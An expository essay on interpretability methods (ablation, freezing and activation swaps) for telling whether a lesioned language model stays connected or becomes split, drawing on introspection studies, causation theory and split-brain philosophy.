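In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none", so saying "yes" was not enough. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, which kept the model from taking cues from its own text.

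Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, respectively, where guessing would give 10%. These rates are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well.

Attention heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. These gate heads promote a report, unlike the gate features in the previous study, which suppress it. When Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

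Replacing most heads one at a time had almost no effect on accuracy, so the researchers looked for the gate heads by searching for sets of heads that changed the answer when replaced together. These sets clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers only once they reached a size between 16 and 32 heads. The final sets had 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of each model's total.

The table shows how often the models answered "none". Zou and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with the one it produced on the same text without an injection.

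| Answered "none" (%) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, nothing ablated | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Router heads ablated | 49.3 | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Gate heads ablated | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |
| Gate heads ablated, router heads held at outputs from injected runs | 76.3 | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| Gate and router heads ablated | 83.4 | 61.4 | 79.4 |
| No injection | 89.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 |

Ablating the gate heads moved all three models most of the way to their behaviour without an injection. Later components could have compensated, but they did not restore the report. This may be partly because the search chose heads by their joint effect on the answer, with later components free to respond. If some heads could back up others, a set that included both would have scored better.

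The table also provides a check for self-repair in the router heads. If they had been compensating for the missing gate heads, ablating them too would have caused a large further loss. It changed the rate by less than 2 points. Holding the router heads at their outputs from injected runs made "none" 5 to 7 points less common than leaving them free, so their response seems to have weakened the report slightly, which is breakage rather than repair. Holding them this way only approximates freezing, because most of the outputs came from an injection at a different word.

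The frozen condition also shows that the report can fail even when the information it needs is supplied. The models mostly answered "none" although the router heads were supplying a position.

Heads outside these two groups and the MLP layers remain untested, and they may matter more in Llama. Zou and colleagues also subtracted the part of the gate heads' outputs that came from changes in what the heads copy. Correct reports fell from 48.3% to 4.4% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.9% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 54.3% in Llama. The researchers did not hold later components fixed, so it is unclear whether other parts of Llama were already carrying the signal or responded to its loss.

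These lesions remove only what the injection changed, so they should do little harm to other processing. But the scoring covered only the eleven permitted answers, so it can't show whether the model kept its general abilities.

### Stopping a concept from coming back

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct control for rerouting. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over many texts, makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to say that token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers call the space of combinations of this few directions the J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, which one theory of consciousness describes as a limited store whose contents are available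 to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

In one experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped that item's concept vector for another item's. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

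That 5% might have come from a separate route to the report, or later layers might have computed the new concept from the remainder and written it back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-space values at their normal levels at every layer and position, which applies freezing to directions instead of heads. The effect fell to zero, so the 5% had also passed through the J-space. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, the same control reduced the effect of the remainder from 28% to 6%.

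Gurnee and colleagues also changed a report without changing other uses of the same information. While the model read a Spanish passage, they replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the language, the model said "French", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when the passage contained a French sentence. The processes that write and check text still had the correct information about the language, while the report followed the altered value. However, the researchers replaced the information used for the report, whereas an ablation would have removed it.

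A broader ablation removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Translation and summarization also got much worse, so the damage was not limited to the model's reports about itself.

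A narrower version of this lesion also made Claude models describe their own experience in more detached and mechanical language, though they still wrote coherently. Their descriptions of a person waiting for news changed in the same way, so the lesion affected descriptions of experience in general. The lesion covered only the first third of the layers where the J-space acts as a workspace. The remaining layers could have rebuilt some of the lost content, in which case the result understates how much these descriptions depend on that content.

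Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show that such rebuilding can hide a lesion completely. In Ouro, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times in each forward pass, each loop tends to reconstruct the workspace content, so an ablation has to cover every remaining loop. An experimenter who ablated the content in only one loop could wrongly conclude that it did not matter. In another model, Huginn, ablations worked only within about two repetitions of its four-layer core. Wang and Reid also found a case where ablating one direction had no effect but ablating ten did.

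### Removing a workspace from built agents

All these experimenters had to find a model's pathways before they could ablate them. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, avoided this problem by building small agents with known connections. The agents, which are not language models, act in a simple grid world and learn by imitating a program that supplies the right actions.

Phua compared four agent designs. A0 responds only to its current observation, and A1 adds a recurrent memory. B1 adds a workspace of four slots, and the part that chooses actions reads from those slots. B2 adds a self-model that summarizes the workspace, the memory and the action the agent is about to take.

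Phua's measures of information access collapsed when all four workspace slots were removed. For partial lesions, Phua describes a graded decline in the abstract, but reports in the introduction that the measures stayed similar at every tested capacity above zero. If the introduction is right, a small part of the workspace was enough to maintain them, like the centimetre of callosal fibres that BT kept. This may be because the agent writes to any free slot and overwrites one when all are full, so even a single slot can carry recent information.

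Self-repair is less of a concern for the complete lesion. The memory could still respond to the loss, but in B1 it affects the action output only through the slots. The collapse is therefore evidence about this design, but it can't show that a trained language model has a similar bottleneck.

Phua also removed the self-model from B2 without giving the agent a substitute connection. The agent still performed its task about as well, but its confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which patients respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. In another test, Phua switched off the self-model and let the agent read the workspace directly. B2 still resisted internal noise, so the self-model could not be the only source of that resistance.

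Phua states that the agents are not conscious. The experiments concern only whether information is available for action and report. Each condition used at most 20 separately trained agents.

### Two disconnected streams

No study has tested whether an ablation leaves a language model with two parts that each continue to process information the other cannot access. The introspection experiments plant a single concept and check whether a single answer reflects it.

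*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), a lesion study of language models, uses the term "dual-stream" in a different sense, for two language pathways in the human brain. The researchers fed the errors of damaged language models into a system trained on data from stroke patients, which predicted where a brain lesion would cause similar errors. When a model made mostly errors of meaning, the predicted lesions matched damage to one of the two pathways. The researchers caution that this pattern may come from the patient data and not from any division within the language models.

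## How to tell a split system from one that reroutes

To find out whether an ablation has disconnected two parts of a model, an experimenter needs a criterion for being connected. Self-repair rules out an obvious criterion, which is that the report would have been different without the part that holds the information. When a model repairs itself, a report can stay the same even after the part that produced it is lost. Philosophers of causation have worked on the same problem since the 1970s.

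### Causes that have a backup

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He saw that an event can have a cause without depending on it. In a standard example, two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and holds fire, and A's bullet kills the dictator. If A hadn't fired, B would have, and the dictator would still have died. The death therefore doesn't depend on A's shot, although A's shot caused it. Philosophers call this preemption, and B is a preempted cause.

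Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which the main component produces the answer and also keeps the backup from producing it. Mueller says that ablating components one at a time would reveal the main cause and miss the backup. That holds only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the loss. If it does, ablating either component alone would change nothing, and the experimenter would miss both. GPT-2 small came close to this. Removing its three name movers reduced the margin by about 5% in Wang and colleagues' measurements and about 11% in Gong and colleagues'.

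Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependence. The death depends on A's bullet in mid-flight, because by then B has already held fire. Similarly, in a transformer, one can remove a name mover's output after the backup heads have read the residual stream but before the model computes its scores. The backups can no longer compensate, so the answer's score loses the name mover's full contribution. This loss is the name mover's direct effect, so the direct effect is a better guide to what produced an answer than the total effect.

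Some causes aren't linked to their effects by a chain of dependence. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. The shattering never depends on Suzy's rock, because Billy's is already on its way and would shatter the bottle anyway. Two backup heads in GPT-2 small, 9.0 and 9.7, are a little like Billy's rock. They write the same output with or without the name movers, and only later parts of the network can change how much that output affects the prediction.

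Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with such cases by freezing. Halpern describes the situation with equations that give each variable's value in terms of others:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would remove the outcome. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whichever variables we hold fixed. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed other variables to take values they didn't actually have, and needed further restrictions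 to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

Experimenters do the same thing when they freeze a component at its intact-run output. In measurements by Gong and colleagues, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 of GPT-2 small's margin of 2.57. Removing them with everything else frozen would leave an average margin of 0.05, so "Mary" would probably lose its lead on many sentences. On those sentences, the name movers are an actual cause of the right answer. If removing any one of them wouldn't change the outcome, the cause is the smallest group whose removal would, and each head in that group is part of the cause.

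Halpern concedes that no convincing argument shows any definition of actual cause to be the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. Here it can be used to identify what produced an answer in the intact model, but not whether information could still get through after a lesion. A dormant backup is not an actual cause of the intact model's answer, but it may keep the damaged model connected.

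### An illustration: two systems with the same margin

The example again uses the text that says Ana's car is red and ends with a question about its colour. The numbers are invented, and the margin is the score of "red" minus the score of "blue". In both systems, A and B, a main link carries the colour from the part that holds it to the part that produces the answer, and a suppressor partly opposes whatever colour the text names. Each system also has another source that adds a little support for "red". In system A, this is a second path that also carries the colour. In system B, it is a guess based on the fact that many cars are red.

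| Contribution to the margin | Both systems, intact | A, link removed | B, link removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main link | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Other support | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both systems still answer "red" by the same margin. The self-repair formula also gives 0.8 for both, because the margin falls by 1.2 after a direct loss of 2.0. The self-repair comes from recruitment in A and from release in B.

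Now change the word "red" in the text to "blue". With the link removed, A's second path supplies "blue", the suppressor opposes "blue", and A answers "blue" by 0.5. B's guess is unaffected, so it still answers "red" by 0.5. We can measure how far the answer follows the text:

sensitivity = (margin when the text says "red" − margin when it says "blue") ÷ 2

Before the lesion, sensitivity to the colour is 1.7 in A and 1.2 in B. The guess in B adds to the margin but not to the sensitivity. After the lesion, sensitivity is 0.5 in A and 0 in B, so only A is still connected with respect to the colour.

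In the table, recruitment occurs in the connected system and release in the split one, but either mechanism can occur in either kind of system. If B's guess had risen to 1.3 while its suppressor stayed at −0.8, B's column would be identical to A's, but its answer would still ignore the text. Likewise, A's column would be identical to B's if A's second path had stayed at 0.5 while its suppressor dropped to 0, and A's answer would still follow the text. To tell the two kinds of system apart, an experimenter has to find out what the remaining support for the answer responds to.

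Rescaling can't create a connection either. If the final normalization multiplied every score by 1.2, both margins would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but B's answer would still not depend on the text.

A connection can also exist when the answers are wrong. If a lesion left only a suppressor that still received the colour, the model would tend to reject whichever colour the text named, and its sensitivity would be −0.8. The model can't reliably avoid the right colour without information about it, so this wouldn't be a split, although an experimenter who looked only at accuracy might take it for one.

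### Changing the content instead of deleting it

The swap resembles Lewis's 2000 theory of causation, in which one event influences another if changing how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. A lighter rock from Suzy would shatter the bottle differently, while a lighter rock from Billy would make no difference. Similarly, the experimenter changes what a part of the model holds instead of removing the part.

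The change can be made in the text or inside the model. Changing the word in the text shows whether the colour reaches the answer by any route, including routes that bypass the part under study. Replacing only that part's activity with its activity on the "blue" text shows whether the part's own copy of the colour reaches the answer. If the answer changes with the text but not with this replacement, it must depend on another copy. The part under study could then be cut off even though the model as a whole answers correctly.

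A large and varied set of possible answers also makes it harder to mistake a crude cue, like those that split-brain patients may use, for the content itself. Choosing between two colours takes only one yes-or-no signal, which almost any side effect of the colour could provide, whereas choosing reliably among eight equally likely colours takes three.

Two objections to Lewis's theory also apply to the swap. In one, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but few people would call it a cause. Likewise, replacing "red" with a rarer word might make a model less confident even if the answering part receives no information about the colour. The experimenter therefore has to check that the answer moves towards the new colour in particular.

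The other objection is that one signal may override another. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Lewis, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. The soldiers hear both orders but obey the major because of his higher rank, so a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Likewise, a swapped colour could arrive but leave a model's report unchanged because another signal overrides it. Before concluding that a model is split, an experimenter should look for small shifts in all the scores, then repeat the swap with the competing signal weakened.

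Checking a route one step at a time can't replace the swap, because dependence does not always carry through a chain of steps. Mueller's example is a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. In a model, the colour might affect how strongly a middle component responds, and that component might affect how confident the answer is, without the answer depending on the colour. Mueller expects such failures to be normal in neural networks unless everything passes through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream.

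### Removing, freezing and control lesions

Once a swap shows that content still arrives, joint removal can locate the route. In system A, removing the second path along with the main link would leave nothing to supply the colour, so the answer would stop following the text. In system B, removing the guess would also lower the margin, but the answer had already stopped following the text before that removal. Joint removal is therefore most informative when the experimenter repeats the swap after each removal instead of relying on the size of the margin.

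Freezing gives a more ambiguous result. If we remove the main link in A and hold the second path at its intact value of 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If we remove the link in B and hold the suppressor at −0.8, the margin is again 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Both systems answer "blue" to a text that says "red". The frozen response therefore mattered in both, but only one of the two responses was passing on the colour.

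Freezing can also put back the information that the lesion removed. The frozen suppressor in B has the output it had in the intact run, when it still received the colour. It would switch from opposing "red" to opposing "blue" when the text changed, so freezing it would move B's sensitivity from 0 to −0.8. An experimenter could mistake this for a surviving connection. To avoid that, the experimenter has to freeze the suppressor at a value that does not reveal the answer, such as its average output over texts with different colours.

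The backup heads that Gupta and colleagues studied responded to removing the sender but not to cutting only its link to a receiver. The two interventions can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a model is split.

An experimenter can also limit how much release contributes to repair by removing enough of the senders. In Pythia-410M, copy suppression had fallen almost to zero by the time Gupta and colleagues had removed ten retrieval heads, so any further repair would have had to come from another source. This does not show whether that source carries the content or only favours a likely answer.

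Ahmad and colleagues looked for information from other routes in their true-or-false experiment. They fitted each component's own term (its contribution when the core is neutral) separately for true and false statements. They interpret the gap between the two as information about truth that reaches the component without going through the core. Allowing for this gap raised the share of variation their lines typically explained from 50–76% to 82–91%, depending on the model. The fit assumes the gap is the same at every dose. If so, the other routes already carried this information in the intact models and did not carry more when the core weakened.

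A study of a split would need control lesions, like the matched sets of heads that Gong and colleagues removed, to show whether an effect is specific to the connection. If removing equally important but unrelated components also stopped the report from following the content, the original lesion might have caused only general damage.

### When the report fails

The opposite error is to infer a split when the ablation has only broken something. A model that no longer outputs the colour may have lost the information about the colour, the ability to process the question, or the ability to produce any sensible answer.

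The aphasia-like lesions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* can cause broad damage. Across 54 lesions, the damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. Restoring every head raised the median to 8, but restoring the best single head raised it only to 5.5. Lesions chosen to produce different kinds of impairment also shared many heads. If one of these models failed to report a piece of information, that would be poor evidence that the information had become isolated.

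Evidence of a split has to include some sign that the isolated content is still in use. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) describes the classic case. Experimenters show a patient the word "key-ring" so that "key" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ring" only the left. The patient reports seeing "ring", but uses the left hand to pick out a picture of a key rather than one of a ring or a key-ring. Without that choice, the missing report could mean that the patient never processed "key" at all.

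In a language model, a probe can show that the content is present, as in the introspection experiments, but not that the model uses it. The swap can show use if the experimenter tests its effect on a second behaviour. Suppose a damaged model can't name the colour of Ana's car but still chooses matching paint for it. If changing the isolated colour changes the choice of paint, the model still uses that colour to choose.

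The second behaviour can be internal to the model. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Mueller measured effects on a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, instead of on the final prediction, and found a chain of features that the original circuit had left out. The chain runs from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number lists and then of increasing sequences. The same approach could show that isolated content still affects later processing in its own part of the model after it has stopped affecting the answer.

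Even then, the model is split only for a particular content and a particular use. Bayne compares two patients, L.B. and N.G. L.B. could name things shown on his left but could not combine information from the two sides of his visual field, while N.G. could combine it but could not name things on her left. A single test of either patient would have been misleading about whether the hemispheres were connected.

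The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern of results:

| After the lesion | Likely reading | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The report follows the swapped content | still connected | the route may have been in use all along |
| The report ignores the swap, another behaviour follows it, and other reports are normal | split for this content and this report | a stronger signal may be overriding the content |
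| No tested behaviour follows the swap | content lost or no longer used | an untested behaviour may still use it |
| Reports on unrelated matters fail too | breakage | general damage may be hiding a split |

### Text that the model writes and rereads

These tests assume that information can only travel inside the model. But each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so its own text can carry information around a lesion. Suppose the car's colour no longer reaches the components that answer questions about colour, but still reaches those that write descriptions. The model writes that the car looks like a fire engine when asked to describe it, and then answers "red" when asked for its colour.

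The simplest way to close this route is to score only the first token of the answer, as Zou and colleagues did in their introspection experiments. To measure how much the model relies on it, an experimenter can replace the revealing words with neutral ones and ask for the colour again. If the correct answer disappears, the answer depended on those words. The experimenter can also give a fresh copy of the model only the written description. If that copy answers "red", the description is sufficient to produce the answer.

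The second check is needed because attention heads can read what the model computed at earlier positions, including information that never appeared in the text it wrote. A correct answer after a long passage of text therefore doesn't show that the model got the information from that text.

Philosophers disagree about whether a route through the outside world can make a human's two hemispheres one mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes Susan Hurley's proposal that a person's movements, and what the person then perceives, can help unify the hemispheres. Peter Godfrey-Smith supports a similar view with evidence from animals. Birds have few direct connections between the halves of the brain, and reptiles and fish have even fewer, yet most of these animals behave as single agents. Opponents reply that the senses and the systems for action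 form a boundary around the mind, so a loop through the outside world is communication rather than unity. An experimenter can establish that text carries information without settling this dispute, but should report the route through text separately from internal routes.

### One mind, two minds or neither

People disagreed about whether dividing a brain would divide the self long before any surgeon had done it. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two. The psychologist William McDougall was so sure it would not that he asked a colleague to perform the operation on him if he ever became incurably ill.

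The current debate depends on distinguishing access unity from phenomenal unity. Two conscious states have access unity if the same systems can use both, for example in speech or reasoning. They have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have them together, as when a driver hears music while watching people cross the road. The tests described so far concern access to information. The philosophers below write about humans, whom everyone in the debate takes to be conscious, and their arguments don't establish that a transformer has any experiences to unify.

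Thomas Nagel suggested in 1971 that split-brain patients may have no whole number of minds. Bayne traces one development of this idea, a partly unified consciousness, to Michael Lockwood. A patient might experience fear together with seeing "key" and together with seeing "ring", but not experience the two words together. This fits the evidence that some information crosses between the hemispheres and some does not. The usual objection is that nobody can conceive of what such a consciousness would be like. Schechter has replied that this would also count against two separate streams of consciousness, since nobody can imagine both from a single point of view. Ruling out both on this ground would mean deciding a question about patients without any evidence from them.

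Bayne defends the switch model, which the psychologist Jerre Levy had proposed earlier. On this view, patients have a single stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres as their attention shifts. Levy and her colleagues showed patients images that joined halves of two different pictures, such as two faces. The patients almost always gave one response, and the other hemisphere gave no sign of disagreeing or of having seen anything. Bayne also cites evidence that the hemispheres share some of their capacity for attention, so a demanding task for one can interfere with the other.

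One objection is that patients should notice when the contents of their experience suddenly change, but they rarely report this. Bayne answers that such switches may be uncommon outside the laboratory, and that brain damage can also prevent people from noticing its effects. In one study, patients who neglected the left side of space imagined standing in a square in Milan and described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined facing the other way, they described the buildings they had just left out and showed no concern about the inconsistency. Christopher Hill separately objects that attention to one spot mostly reduces attention to nearby places on the same side, which is weak support for competition between the hemispheres.

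Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness and two minds, each with its own perspective, but is still one person. The main difficulty for this view is that patients behave so normally in daily life. Defenders can reply that eye and head movements usually give both hemispheres the same information, so their experiences match. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two experiences with the same content at the same time, since nothing in the subject's experience would distinguish them. This objection is weaker against Schechter because she holds that there are two subjects.

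Her view also supports an argument against partial unity. If each perspective belongs to a different subject, and an experience can belong to only one subject, the two perspectives can't share a feeling of fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the second premise, because two subjects might overlap physically and the overlapping part might be enough to produce a single shared experience.

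### Whether an unused route counts

A further problem is that a backup can connect two parts after a lesion even if it carried nothing between them before. Suppose two intact systems have identical activity, but one has a dormant path that would carry the colour if the main link failed. It is unclear whether the dormant path makes that system more unified than the other.

One reason to count a dormant path toward a system's unity is that unity may depend on how the system is built. Bayne uses this kind of principle to criticize the view that patients have one stream of consciousness at home and two in the laboratory. He argues that the structure of consciousness depends on neural structure, which does not fundamentally change when a patient walks into a laboratory. If neural structure includes unused connections, a dormant path could count.

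Hurley's account supports the opposite conclusion. She ties unity to the causal processes actually taking place, and a dormant path adds nothing to those. Halpern's definition of actual causation is consistent with this in one respect, since it does not count a preempted backup as a cause of what happened. It would also be strange if cutting a dormant path made a person's experience less unified without changing any other brain activity.

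Access unity does not settle the matter, because "accessible" can mean different things. If it means that the system can use the content in its present state, a path that opens only after damage does not count. If it means that the system could use the content under some wider range of conditions, the path might count, but we would have to specify how wide that range is.

It is safer to treat the intact and damaged models as two systems. If the report still follows the content after a lesion, the two are connected in the damaged model. The intact model may have relied on the same route, on another one or on both. It may also have had no connection between them, since an ablation can in principle open a closed route. Macar and colleagues suspect this happened when they removed the refusal direction and the model reported more injected concepts.

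### Why information flow may not settle shared experience

Two subjects can exchange information without sharing an experience. Two people on the telephone can tell each other what they see and act on what they hear, but neither has the other's visual experience. A successful transfer of information between two hemispheres could likewise produce a second experience with the same content rather than a shared one.

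Failures of transfer are also hard to interpret. In an experiment Bayne describes, people with intact brains had to press a key as quickly as possible if they saw a target letter masked with other letters. They often pressed the correct key and then immediately apologized for making a mistake. The information apparently reached the hand without reaching speech, but few people would conclude that they had two streams of consciousness.

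Bayne and David Chalmers once similarly proposed that split-brain patients' experiences might be unified even though no single system could use all the contents. They based this on experiments in which people briefly saw an array of letters and could report only some of them. Bayne later gave the proposal up because the people in those experiments said they had seen more than they could name, and split-brain patients don't say this. He still treats a failure of access as good evidence, though not proof, of separate experiences.

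The dispute between Bayne and Schechter shows most clearly why information flow may not be enough. The switch model and the two-stream model largely agree on which information each hemisphere has and how little passes between them, but they differ on whether the hemisphere not in control is conscious at that moment. A complete map of the routes between the hemispheres would not settle this without a theory of which processing is conscious, for example a theory of whether consciousness requires attention.
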